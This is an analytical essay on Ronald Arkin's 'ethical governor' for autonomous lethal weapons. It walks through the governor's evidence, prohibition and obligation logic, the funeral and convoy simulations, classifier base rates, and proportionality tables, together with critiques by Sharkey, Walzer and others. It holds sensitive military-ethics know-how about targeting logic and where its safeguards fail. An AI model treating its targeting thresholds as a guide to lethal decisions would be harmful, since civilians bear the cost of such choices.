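### Legal duties that do not authorise force

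The obligations in the laws of war, such as taking precautions, warning civilians and caring for the wounded, hardly ever concern firing. Someone translating a treaty would naturally want to give these duties the type "obligation".

Entering the duty to warn civilians as an obligation would be a serious mistake in this design, because the formula treats any applicable obligation as a reason to use lethal force. Suppose the translator gives that obligation the condition "civilians in target area". When civilians appear near a target, the condition becomes true and the obligation set is satisfied. If no prohibition applies, the robot then has permission to fire because civilians are present.

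Duties that an attacker has to fulfil before firing, including many of the precautions, can go into the prohibition set instead. "Warn the civilians before attacking" becomes "do not attack if nobody has given a warning", perhaps with an exception for cases where a warning is impossible. The robot would still not give the warning itself, but it would hold fire until somebody did.

The duty to care for the wounded cannot be expressed as a rule about when to fire, because it continues after the shooting stops. Other software could carry out such duties, but they do not belong in the obligation set. Naming the stored type "obligation to use lethal force" would make designers less tempted to put them there.

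### The discretion of a soldier

A soldier ordered to attack a lawful target may still decide not to shoot. Arkin and colleagues discuss such cases as "the soldier's dilemma". They ask, for example, whether troops facing an openly hostile child soldier have another course of action, even if the law allows them to shoot. They also consider lawful attacks that would be dishonourable or would turn the survivors into the next generation of enemies, and they accept that the best choice may be to abandon an attack.

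The paper cites Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, on the soldier's dilemma. In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked a loop around them with some goats. She was reporting their position by radio. Scharre believes the laws of war allowed them to shoot her, and he recalls that nobody on the team even suggested it.

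A robot with Arkin's governor would have acted according to its orders. If they covered only armed men, it would have held fire. If they required attacks on anyone spotting for the enemy, and no prohibition mentioned children, it would have treated the girl the same way as the convoy on the open road. The formula has no further step for taking into account that the target is a small child.

Matthias objects that the governor overlooks "the central role of conscience and dissent in morality". How far this objection applies depends partly on the controller attached to the governor. Permission to fire doesn't force the robot to fire, because the controller has to propose the attack. In the demonstrations, the controller proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so the robot fired whenever the governor permitted it. Arkin's group chose this behaviour to test the governor and expected a robot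 in service to have a more restrained controller. Engineers could build one without changing the formula, but they would still have to specify what should make it hold back, which is the difficult part of giving a machine anything like a conscience.

The later project doesn't solve this problem either. Arkin and colleagues propose scoring autonomous weapons with a number for legal compliance and optional letters for abilities beyond it. One letter stands for reasoning about context to help "the warfighter" with difficult choices, which suggests that a person would still make those choices.

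The best defense of the design is that it moves discretion from the person who shoots to the people who write the orders. A commander who wants to spare children can add a prohibition on attacking anyone who appears to be under 15, even where the law would allow the attack. If its sensors can judge age well enough, the robot will follow that rule even when the soldiers beside it have just lost a friend. Some defenders of autonomous weapons go further and think it is a gain for the rule of law that the robot can't reconsider at the last minute. A soldier who is free to spare the girl is also free to kill the driver of the fuel truck when he has no particular need to, and the obligation requirement removes both freedoms.

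This answer is strong when the commander can foresee the occasion for mercy, but much weaker when nobody foresees it, as was probably the case with the girl with goats and a radio.

The robot's restraint also depends on narrow orders. If the commander writes "attack any enemy in the kill zone", the robot is obliged to attack nearly every lawful target, including the fuel truck. It has no freedom to refrain, as a soldier does, and it has now lost the restraint that was supposed to make up for this. Commanders have a reason to write broad orders, since a narrow one may let an important target escape. Matthias argues that the comparison with Watt's governor hides a clash of interests. The owner of a steam engine wants it to stay within a safe speed, whereas an army that installs an ethical governor also wants its drone to destroy things.

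Staff could check for this problem before a mission by running the orders against a few hundred recorded scenes and counting the lawful targets the drone would not fire on. If it would fire on all of them, the obligation requirement is not restraining it.

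## How the governor checks an action and blocks it

Each time the controller proposes to use a weapon, the governor has to establish afresh the facts that permission to fire depends on, such as whether the target is near a hospital, before it can apply any rule. In the prototype, one part of the governor turns data into facts and the other tests the rules against them.

### One cycle

Suppose a drone's controller proposes to fire a missile at three trucks. The governor handles the proposal in seven steps:

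1. The evidence generator takes in the proposed action, the sensor data and the mission's boundaries, along with any intelligence from outside the robot. From these it derives true-or-false assertions such as "target within kill zone".
2. It writes the assertions to the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the other half of the governor can read.
3. The constraint marshaller fetches the active constraints from long-term and short-term memory.
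4. The constraint interpreter tests the prohibitions against the assertions. If the condition of any prohibition is true, the attack fails.
5. If no prohibition applies, the interpreter tests the obligations and needs at least one whose condition is true.
6. If it finds one, the collateral damage estimator looks for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm within the limit.
7. The lethality permitter, a gate between the controller and the actuators, lets the attack through or replaces it with something non-lethal. In the prototype, a drone whose attack fails simply resumes its mission.

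The generator recomputes all the evidence each cycle, so if a bus pulls up beside the trucks, the next cycle can reach a different result. This protection ends when the missile leaves the aircraft, because the published design has no step for diverting a weapon in flight.

Arkin's group describes two messages that the permitter can receive. One suppresses the attack after a failed test, and the other reports that the attack has passed every test. The group does not specify what happens if neither arrives, for example because the interpreter has crashed. If the permitter blocks only when it receives a suppression message, the missile would launch. Requiring explicit approval would prevent this, which is safer and fits the rule that permission to fire must be true before the robot can shoot.

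### Reports and surrenders

When a prohibition blocks an attack, the governor reports the violated constraint to the operator and the deliberative layer. If the trucks were too close to a hospital, the planner might have the drone follow them until they are well past it.

A report is less informative when the attack fails for lack of an order, because every obligation has failed and no single rule explains the result. The published algorithm has no specific instruction for a target that the sensors have not identified well enough. The robot does not fire, but the algorithm does not make it look again. Elsewhere the group suggests that the robot could use special tactics to become more certain, which might mean circling to see the target from another side.

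After a prohibition blocks an attack, the algorithm checks whether a previously identified target has since surrendered or been wounded. If so, it changes the target's status to noncombatant, and the robot notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

This check cannot protect anyone by itself, because the program reaches it only after a prohibition has stopped the attack. Someone must have encoded a ban on attacking people who surrender, and the evidence generator must have recognised the surrender. If either is missing and no other rule stops the attack, the program moves on to the obligations, and the robot may kill the person surrendering. Engineers could reduce the danger by moving the check ahead of the prohibitions, though the robot would still have to recognise the surrender.

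### The funeral simulation

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The drone flew a set path over two kill zones, the first of which contained a cemetery. It had authority to attack enemy tanks, small convoys and "musters" (groups of soldiers).

There the drone detected a muster attending a funeral and identified it with confidence. The group had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so it proposed an attack. The evidence generator asserted, among other things, that the target was a muster, that the drone had identified it, that it was inside a kill zone and that it was close to a cultural landmark. The interpreter then tested the prohibitions. The group printed three of them:

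| Prohibition | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks outside the mission's boundaries | The target is in a kill zone | Not violated |
| No attacks near cultural property | The target is identified and near a cultural landmark | Violated |
| No attacks on civilian hospitals | The hospital is in the other kill zone | Not violated |

One violation was enough to block the attack. The interpreter sent a suppression message, the permitter stopped the attack, and the deliberative layer received the cultural-property rule as the reason. The scenario ended before the interpreter reached the obligations, although the mission covered musters.

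The demonstration shows that the logic runs as designed. The system turned data into assertions, matched them to the right rule, and blocked the weapon in time. In the group's other published scenario, the governor allowed an attack on a convoy, so it doesn't pass such tests merely by blocking everything. This is a reasonable result for a proof of concept.

The simulation shows almost nothing about how a real drone would behave over a real cemetery. The scene was scripted, and the simulation supplied both the identity of the soldiers and the position of the cemetery. The group reported no run in which the sensors mistook villagers for a gathering of soldiers, or in which the map omitted the cemetery. It also gave no error rate, and repeating the scene with the same inputs would only have produced the same answer.

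### The cemetery in Afghanistan

Arkin and colleagues modelled the scenario "loosely after a real world event". In July 2006 a US drone photographed a large group of Taliban fighters standing in rows in southern Afghanistan. The picture became public that September on an NBC correspondent's blog, and the US military then acknowledged that it had considered bombing the group. CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban* reports that the military put the group at more than 100 and NBC put it at 190.

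In its statement, the military said that US forces watched the men for "a significant period of time" and concluded that they were on the grounds of a cemetery, "likely" holding a funeral for insurgents who had died in a coalition operation earlier that day. It did not say why US forces held fire. NBC reported that officers had wanted to use the missiles on a Predator drone, but that rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. An unnamed officer told the network about the excitement at finding the group and the frustration that followed.

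If NBC was right, the American officers obeyed a rule of engagement, whereas the simulated drone obeyed a constraint labelled "Laws of war", which is much harder to change in Arkin's design. Defense officials also told reporters that they could not promise always to avoid religious and cultural sites, since militants often take cover in them. That sounds more like a policy with exceptions than the flat ban in the simulation.

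The US military decided not to strike the group "at that specific location and time", and the governor's block is also temporary. The cultural-property condition becomes false once the mourners walk far enough from the graves. The drone may then attack them on the road home, along with any relatives who came to the burial, if they are still in the kill zone, an order covers them, and the attack passes the later test for civilian harm.

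In *Killing Made Easy*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) uses insurgents burying their dead as an example of when lethal force is inappropriate. The governor blocked an attack in that situation, but only because of the location. Nothing in its evidence represented a funeral. If the same men had buried their friends in an unmarked field, no prohibition in the published list would have stopped the attack.

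### Certainty and the threshold

The robot must classify a person before it can apply these rules. In Arkin's design, the perception system labels each possible target (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and λ is the certainty of that classification. People set a threshold τ for each class before the mission. If τ for "combatant" is 0.9, a man rated (combatant, 0.93) passes the threshold, but the robot may not attack a man rated (combatant, 0.85).

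The prototype's constraints don't use λ. They use only the assertion "TargetDiscriminated", which is either true or false, so they don't distinguish a target that barely passes from one that is almost certain. The published algorithm for choosing a weapon doesn't use λ either. A designer could reasonably want a robot to accept less risk to bystanders when its identification of the target is less certain, but the prototype has discarded λ by that stage.

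A high λ can also mislead people about how often the robot is right. In an invented example, a drone watches 1,000 people in a town, 2 percent of whom are combatants. Its classifier is right 95 percent of the time for both combatants and civilians.

| | Labelled "combatant" | Labelled "civilian" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatants | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilians | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

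The classifier labels 68 people as combatants, and only 19 of them are. The label is therefore correct about 28 percent of the time. As a formula:

0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

Most of the errors are civilians mislabeled as combatants, because civilians far outnumber combatants. In a trench where half the people are combatants, the same classifier's "combatant" label would be correct 95 percent of the time. To reach that figure in the town while still detecting 95 percent of the combatants, the classifier could mislabel only about one civilian in a thousand.

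The effect of the threshold depends on what λ means. If a λ of 0.95 means that 95 percent of people with this rating really are combatants, a threshold of 0.9 works as a commander would expect. If λ only reflects how the classifier performed in a laboratory test with equal numbers of soldiers and civilians, the same threshold could let the drone attack mostly civilians. The design allows different thresholds for different missions, but the staff who set them need a fair idea of how many combatants the robot will meet, which they may not have in a town where fighters wear ordinary clothes.

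A second look at the 68 people would help a lot if it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first look's errors. About 18 combatants and 2 or 3 civilians would keep the "combatant" label, which would then be correct about 88 percent of the time. But the errors are probably related, because a farmer whose shovel looks like a rifle from above is likely to look the same a minute later from the same height. A different sensor or a lower angle would help more than another frame of the same video.

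### Does the design assume away the difficult part?

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) calls Arkin's governor a "back-end system" that depends on information from other systems that nobody has yet built. It has no sensors of its own and cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. He objects to lawyers citing Arkin's work as progress on discrimination because, in his view, Arkin only suggests that machines will solve the problem one day.

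Sharkey lists three things that robots lack:

- Adequate sensors and vision. Cameras and infrared sensors may show that something is human, but in 2012 they revealed little more, and British teenagers could defeat surveillance cameras with a hooded jacket.
- A definition of "civilian" that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.
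- Common sense and awareness of the battlefield, which a robot would need even if it could tell a uniform from a shirt.

The first point has held up least well. Sharkey thought that robots might gain some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, but image recognition has improved much faster than that.

His second point is also weaker than it looks. Under Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and the governor works in much the same way. It does not need a definition of "civilian" if it holds fire on everyone it cannot positively identify as a combatant. But the program would still need some way to recognise civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities.

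The third point is the strongest. Sharkey mentions children forced to carry empty rifles, and he imagines a little girl pointing her ice cream at a robot to offer it some. A better camera may well distinguish an ice cream from a pistol. It would help less with the children, because their rifles are real and it would identify them correctly.

He overstates some points, though this doesn't affect his main objection. He writes that the governor has no inference engine, but the prototype has a simple one, the interpreter that tests the constraints. The governor also has a crude way of settling conflicts between rules, since prohibitions always take precedence.

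The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems*, argues that the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and military necessity implicitly require human judgement. Engineers could in theory answer Sharkey's objection with a good enough machine, but on Asaro's view even a perfect classifier would not comply, because the law requires a person to decide. The treaties' drafters wrote for human commanders and seldom had reason to state that a human must do the judging. The weight of Asaro's argument depends on whether one reads human judgement in the treaties as a requirement or merely as an assumption of the time, and governments have not settled which.

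### Facts that need reasoning

The researcher Gordon Briggs makes a point about machine ethics in general that applies well to the governor. A system that reasons correctly from facts still needs the facts, and establishing them can take complex reasoning of its own. The assertions on the governor's blackboard look alike, but they differ enormously in what lies behind them:

| Assertion | What the robot needs to establish it |
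|---|---|
| Target within kill zone | Coordinates and a map |
| Target near a medical facility | A map that includes every clinic, including the one that opened yesterday |
| Target is a muster | A way to tell a group with a common purpose from a crowd |
| Target is discriminated | Knowledge of who the people are and what they are doing |
| Target has surrendered | An understanding of what a gesture means and whether the person means it |

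In the last two rows, applying the rule is easier than establishing the facts it depends on. Applying "Do not attack anyone who has surrendered" takes one step of logic once the robot has established that a man has surrendered. To establish that, it may have to infer why he dropped his rifle, whether he has seen the drone and what he expects to happen next. Sharkey similarly argues that telling insurgents from civilians requires a "theory of mind", the ability to understand other people's intentions and predict their actions.

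The robot also has to know which facts to look for. Three men digging beside a road at night might be burying a bomb or mending a water pipe, and knowing that the village reported a burst main that afternoon could help the robot tell which. The evidence generator computes the assertions that its designers thought of, and a burst main is unlikely to be one of them.

Current AI models offer a partial answer because they can describe a scene and reason about what the people in it are probably doing, which was far beyond the programs Sharkey had in mind in 2012. A designer could let such a model write the assertions and keep the governor's simple rules. The operator could still read the rule that allowed an attack, but the decision would depend mainly on the model's judgement that "target is discriminated" is true, and that judgement is much harder to inspect.

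### Arkin's reply

Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the design assumes discrimination, and they concede that accurate discrimination is beyond the state of the art "in most situations". Arkin describes the governor as a means of acting properly on information once other people's systems can supply it.

Arkin's humanitarian case depends heavily on perception, which he left to other researchers. That is a fair division of labour, but it limits what the simulations can support.

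He expects that better sensors and faster processing of more data will eventually let machines discriminate better than people. Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) make a similar forecast in *The Future of War*. They accept that the weapons of their day could not reliably tell combatants from noncombatants, but think the trend in technology makes it reasonable to expect that later ones will. They set feasibility aside and argue about whether such weapons would be desirable, so their paper is little help to anyone who doubts the forecast.

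This expectation is convincing for tanks and much less so for people in ordinary clothes. More sensors will provide more data on things like heat, shape and metal, but telling whether a man with a phone is directing mortars or calling his sister requires knowing what he is saying and to whom. A network could supply an intercepted call that might settle the question, so extra data can help if it is the right kind.

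Arkin's best reply is that a robot that need not protect itself can hold fire while λ is low and move in for a closer look. The invented example shows how valuable that look could be. However, the argument compares robots with infantry. The crew of a remotely piloted drone sits thousands of miles away and also risks nothing by waiting. In the 2006 case, people watched through a drone's camera for a long time and then held fire. An autonomous drone can improve on such a crew only through better perception and judgement.

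### Recent evidence on recognition

Armed forces seldom publish how often their recognition software is wrong. In 2024 Bloomberg reported accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. It said that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. Tanks ought to be among the easier targets to identify, since they are large and rarely owned by civilians.

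Figures from Ukraine look better, but they measure how often drones hit their targets rather than how well software identifies an enemy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attack drones from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. A person typically identifies and picks the target, and the software keeps tracking it when jamming cuts the radio link.

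The best-known figure for identifying people comes from Gaza. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants, after a check of a sample found it right about 90 percent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. If the report is accurate, the 90 percent seems to be the share of marked people who had links to a militant group, so it should be compared with the 28 percent in the invented example rather than the 95. It would be far higher than 28, but about one marked person in ten would still have had no such link. A link to an armed group also does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

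These figures predate the AI models of late 2026, which probably recognise objects better, but they show that Arkin's assumption did not come true by itself in the fifteen years after he made it. A governor with a high threshold might have been a useful addition to any of these systems, provided that its λ accurately reflected the error rate.

### Building the limits into each behaviour

The governor acts only after the controller has proposed an action. Arkin's 2007 report also describes a complementary method, ethical behavioural control, which builds the constraints into the behaviours themselves. A behaviour that attacks convoys would respond only to convoys that the robot has identified and that are inside the kill zone and away from hospitals. It would produce no attack on a convoy beside a hospital, so the governor would have nothing to block. Only behaviours that can use lethal force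 need such limits, so the behaviour that keeps the drone from hitting a hill can stay unchanged.

The demonstrations did not use this method, so their controller proposed attacking the funeral. In his 2010 article, Arkin still listed as unsolved the problem of how to guarantee that behaviours produce only responses within strict ethical limits.

Putting the rules in both the behaviours and the governor protects against some faults. If a programmer leaves the hospital rule out of one behaviour, the governor can still apply it. But both layers rely on the same perception, so if the sensors label a civilian bus as an enemy truck, neither will catch the error. Staff also have to update each rule in both places. If they correct a constraint in the governor's memory but not in the behaviours, the robot will keep following the old version wherever it is stricter.

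Limits on single behaviours also do not guarantee that the combined action is safe. A controller of this type often blends the outputs of several behaviours, for instance by adding their steering commands. If one behaviour shifts the aim point east, away from a hospital, and another shifts it west, away from a school, each correction is sensible, but together they can cancel out and leave both buildings inside the blast. The governor can catch this because it checks the final proposal, after the outputs are blended.

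The governor is less likely to catch harm that builds up over several actions. For example, a drone might jam all radios in an area, then broadcast a demand that the fighters below surrender by radio, and attack when nobody answers. Jamming and broadcasting are both permissible under Arkin's formalism because they are non-lethal. When the controller proposes the attack, the evidence shows enemy soldiers in a kill zone who have not surrendered. The attack can pass every test, even though the drone's jamming made it impossible for the soldiers to reply.

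Two drones could do something similar by destroying two bridges. Each bridge may be a lawful target while the other stands, but losing both could cut a town off from its only hospital. A translator could write a prohibition for either case, such as "do not attack a group for failing to answer while jamming is active", if the evidence generator kept a record of what the robots had already done. The prototype's generator describes the current state of the robot and its targets, and the published design includes no such record.

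## Choosing a weapon and limiting civilian harm

An attack that has been ordered and violates no prohibition can still kill too many civilians. The number killed depends on the weapon and where the drone releases it, so the governor cannot rule out excessive harm by testing one stored condition. Instead, the collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and release point that would destroy the target with acceptable harm, and the governor blocks the attack if there isn't one.

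### How the search works

The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It checks each release position from which that weapon would work against the prohibitions again, because a bomb that hits a truck can also damage the clinic next door. It then estimates the harm from each position that passes and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is still too high for the target's priority, the estimator switches to a less effective weapon and repeats the process.

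The search can end in three ways:

- Every combination of weapon and position violates a prohibition, so the governor blocks the attack.
- Some combinations violate no prohibition, but all of them would do more harm than the target's priority allows. The governor blocks the attack.
- A combination passes both tests. The governor permits the attack, but only with that weapon from that position.

Arkin's group calls the harm figure "carnage" and computes it "in a utilitarian manner", meaning that it adds up each option's damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy combatants and friendly troops. The group did not publish the weights, so readers can't tell how many damaged houses count as much as one death. It also did not explain why enemy casualties count as harm, even though the legal test of proportionality leaves them out and killing enemy soldiers is often the purpose of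 the attack.

The group invented the blast figures for each weapon. In the group's published examples, the program counts civilian casualties out to twice the distance at which it counts enemy ones. A real blast would harm both at the same range, so the extra distance is presumably a safety margin, which is a sensible precaution.

### Low harm or the least harm

The search, which the group describes as minimising collateral damage, does so for only one weapon at a time. It stops once it finds an acceptable release position for the most effective weapon, without checking whether another weapon would do less harm. Suppose a bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying a truck and would probably kill one bystander, while a missile has an 85 percent chance and would kill nobody. The drone drops the bomb if the truck's priority allows one death.

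In *Proportionality and Necessity*, the philosopher Hurka (2014) separates two conditions that this search combines. Proportionality concerns how the harm compares with the benefit, and necessity, in his sense, concerns whether a less harmful means was available. The bomb could satisfy proportionality but fail necessity. Similarly, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.

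Engineers could fix this by comparing all the weapons before choosing one, but they would have to decide how much effectiveness to give up. Giving up five percentage points to save a life seems an easy choice. But in the prototype's invented figures, the bomb has a 90 percent chance of success against a small convoy and the missile only 20 percent, so the missile would probably fail and is not really an alternative.

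### How much harm each priority allows

The prototype uses this table to decide how much harm is acceptable:

| Target's military necessity, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) | No expected collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May attack | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | May attack | May attack | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | May attack | May attack | May attack | Blocked |
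| 4 | May attack | May attack | May attack | Blocked |
| 5 | May attack | May attack | May attack | May attack |

At priority 2, the drone may attack only if it expects no collateral damage or a low level of it. The rows for priorities 3 and 4 are identical and also set a limit on expected damage. At priority 5, the drone may attack whatever level of damage it expects.

Arkin's group calls the values "purely hypothetical", so they should not be judged as a proposal for real wars. The form of the table matters more, because any army that adopted the design would have to fill in a similar one and define "low", "medium" and "high", which the group left undefined.

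Michael Walzer, the philosopher whose principle of double intention Arkin adopted, thinks that arguments about proportionality tend towards two extremes. In Walzer (2020), *Proportionality and Responsibility*, his example of the permissive extreme is a German tank factory in a working-class neighbourhood during the Second World War. The factory mattered so much that the Allies could describe almost any number of civilian deaths as "not disproportionate". At the other extreme, the target is one fighter hiding in a village, and even a few deaths seem hard to justify. The table reproduces both extremes. The test forbids nothing at priority 5, in the bottom row, and at priority 1, in the top row, it forbids any attack that the program predicts will harm civilians. The law is stricter than the bottom row, because harm can be excessive even when the target is very valuable.

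The priority is also a crude measure of what an attack would achieve. In the simulations, all the small enemy units in the mission area shared one number, so a convoy taking ammunition to a battle would have had the same priority as one taking laundry away from it. Calling the priority "military necessity" makes this harder to notice. In a later paper for DARPA, Arkin instead uses the term for a requirement that force bring some military advantage. That is closer to the law, and it is a yes-or-no condition rather than a score.

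### The convoy and the taxi

The group demonstrated the search in a simulation with the same drone as in the funeral scenario. In the second kill zone, the drone identified an enemy convoy with a regional hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor found no violated prohibition, and the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applied, so the estimator began its search.

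One release position for a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital, which violated a prohibition. Positions that would have damaged the apartment building were unacceptable because the harm was too great for a target of this priority. The estimator eventually found a position that left both buildings outside the area of structural damage, though the bomb might still kill the people in the taxi. No position avoided civilian casualties completely, and the governor permitted the attack.

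Arkin's group described the necessity of attacking the target in two ways. It called the necessity "relatively low" and gave it the value 2 when introducing the simulations, but called it "moderate", which sounds more like 3, when describing the convoy. The table allows only low collateral damage at 2, but also allows medium damage at 3. The group judged the expected casualties to be low, so the table allows the attack at either value. But if a lawyer classed the deaths of the civilians in the taxi as medium damage, the governor would have to block the attack at 2 and could allow it at 3.

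The demonstration shows that the governor can change an attack as well as block it. It is weaker evidence that the estimate of harm is reliable, because the simulation supplied the positions of the buildings and the taxi. The program also drew a smaller circle for structural damage than for civilian casualties, so a building could be outside the damage circle but inside the casualty circle. The group did not explain how it counted people inside such a building.

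### Why the hospital did not protect the convoy

The governor allowed the attack on the convoy near a hospital but blocked the attack on the soldiers at the funeral, who were close to graves, because the two prohibitions depend on different things. The cultural-property rule depends on the target's position, so it blocks an attack near a landmark with any weapon, however small. The hospital rule in the convoy simulation depended on the weapon's effects, so it ruled out only the release positions that would damage the hospital.

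The group did not comment on this difference, but it may have decided the outcome of both simulations. If the hospital rule had used the target's position, the convoy would have escaped. If the cultural-property rule had used the weapon's effects, the estimator might have found a way to attack the mourners without damaging the cemetery.

A rule based on effects is closer to the law. It is still stricter than the general rule on incidental damage, because it forbids any structural damage to the hospital, whatever the target's value. But it depends on an accurate blast estimate, while a rule based on position requires only a map and a distance. A designer could reasonably use both, with a short minimum distance in case the estimate is wrong.

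### Absolute limits and a utilitarian sum

The hospital and the apartment building both survived, but only the hospital was protected from damage whatever the target's priority. The apartment building was safe because the target's priority was too low. At priority 5, the table would have allowed the drone to destroy the building with everyone in it, provided no other prohibition applied.

The design therefore uses absolute prohibitions to remove some options and a utilitarian calculation to add up the consequences of the rest. The laws of war have a similar structure, though it can look arbitrary if the hospital is empty and the apartments are full. In the 2008 Opinio Juris blog post *The Ethically Ideal Autonomous Battlefield Robot as Ethically Ideal Human Soldier*, law professor Kenneth Anderson calls the ban on directly targeting civilians "categorical", while he describes proportionality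 as weighing military necessity against the damage to civilians.

In the prototype, changing the hospital rule in long-term memory takes two keys, but Arkin's group described no similar safeguard for the priority number. A staff officer who badly wants a convoy destroyed could raise the number from 2 to 5 without changing any prohibition. Most civilians are not in hospitals or monuments, so the number protects far more people than the two-key rules do. It should have at least the same protection, and the governor's log should record who set it and when.

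### Double effect and double intention

Arkin's group based this step on Walzer's principle of double intention, which revises the older doctrine of double effect. Under double effect, an attacker may cause civilian deaths he foresees if he does not intend them and they are not disproportionate to the military advantage.

The older doctrine is easy to abuse. The legal philosopher Luban (2011) points out in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* that a soldier could apparently avoid blame by concentrating on the military target and then doing what he was going to do anyway. Walzer therefore requires an attacker to intend that civilians not die and to act on that intention, even at some risk. His example is Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into cellars in France in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could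 come out, although this would also have alerted any Germans, who might have come out shooting.

The prototype's search partly meets Walzer's demand. The drone moves the release position to spare the people in the apartment building, instead of firing at the convoy and treating their deaths as a side effect. A program has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but Walzer cares about what soldiers do to protect civilians, and a search can do some of that.

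However, the search covers only weapons and release positions, so it leaves out measures Richards might have recognised, such as giving a warning. The drone also does not consider waiting ten minutes in case the taxi drives off, and the estimator takes the number of civilians as given. Walzer expects soldiers to make some effort to find out how many civilians are at risk. He also argues that warnings alone are not enough, because many people stayed behind in the American free-fire zones in Vietnam. Some were old or sick, and others had nowhere to go.

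Because of the search order, the drone gives up its most effective weapon only when that weapon would exceed the limit in the table. Walzer agrees that precautions should not endanger the mission, so he might accept using the bomb instead of a missile that will probably fail. He would probably not accept using it instead of the missile with an 85 percent chance of success, since he thinks soldiers should take slightly more risk to greatly reduce the risk to civilians.

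### How much risk a robot should take

For human soldiers, the hardest question about double intention is how much danger they must accept. According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the dominant view in the just war tradition is that combatants must, up to a point, accept a greater risk themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians. Where that point lies is disputed. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire. NATO had no combat deaths, but Luban notes that the bombing was reportedly less precise and killed more civilians as a result.

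The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin argued in 2005 that an army should put the safety of its own soldiers ahead of that of enemy civilians outside its control, because a soldier is a citizen in uniform. Walzer and Avishai Margalit replied with a series of cases in which fighters hold hostages in a kibbutz and only the identity of the hostages changes: Israelis, sympathetic Americans, American protesters or Lebanese villagers. They argued that the soldiers should take the same risks in every case.

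Much of this dispute does not apply to a drone. Because a drone is not a fellow citizen, even Kasher and Yadlin's argument gives no reason to protect the drone itself at the expense of enemy civilians. It could fly low for a better view and a more accurate shot. The published search does not penalize a position for exposing the drone.

However, Anderson notes that armies also value their equipment and are often willing to lose many soldiers to protect vital machines. If a commander has only two drones left, losing one may affect the whole campaign, so he could count its survival as part of the military advantage. That would be legitimate, but it would weaken Arkin's argument that robots can take risks to protect civilians.

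### Can a program compare lives with military advantage?

The main objection to this step is that proportionality compares things that have no common unit. Anderson called military necessity and civilian damage "incommensurable" while Arkin's project was still in progress. Lawyers had the same difficulty with human commanders. A committee reviewed the 1999 NATO bombing for the UN tribunal on the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), and its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* gives two easy cases. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, but it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby. Most cases are less clear, and the committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm. It left those values to the judgement of a "reasonable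 military commander".

Critics of autonomous weapons conclude that a machine cannot apply such a standard. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that the rules can involve subjective decisions and that following them often requires human judgement. Walzer similarly calls the amount of care that soldiers owe civilians a judgement call and rejects any suggestion that "the risk should be 9 or 17 or 33". A table with five levels of necessity has the sort of precision he rejects.

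One reply is that people have no common unit either, and they still decide. A commander who approves a strike in effect puts some value on the lives it will take, even if he never states it. The prototype's table at least makes the values visible before anyone dies. A reader can quickly see that rows 3 and 4 are the same and that row 5 has no limit. The ICTY committee's lawyer and commander could each fill in a copy and argue about the cells where they differed.

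Outsiders could test the program's decisions as well as the table. Opinio Juris' *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) raises the idea of an "ethical Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers pass for a person's. An army might, for example, give experienced officers and the program the same hundred cases and ask a panel to judge the decisions without knowing who made them. This would show whether the program's choices were ones a reasonable commander might make, though it would not create a common unit.

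Visible values also have drawbacks. An enemy who learned them would know how many civilians to keep around a target. Armies therefore have a reason to keep the values secret, which would prevent the public from inspecting them. Staff may also treat a limit as an allowance. A commander whose screen shows "within limits" may not look for a plan that kills fewer civilians, as he or she might if each death had to be justified.

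Other lawyers deny that the machine has to make the judgement. On the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, Rebecca Crootof argued that autonomous weapons are weapons rather than commanders, so the machine itself should not be compared with a reasonable commander. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Schmitt (2013) accuses Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of a lawful weapon. On his distinction, a robot that cannot assess proportionality might still be lawful to use where there are no civilians to harm.

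These replies work well for a drone that hunts tanks in a desert, but less well for the convoy, because the commander who chose the priority before take-off did not know about the taxi. He set a general trade-off, and the program applied it to people he had never considered. The legal judgement is supposed to concern the harm and advantage expected from a particular attack, so the objection still largely holds whenever the program has to supply those details itself.

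### Collateral damage estimates in practice

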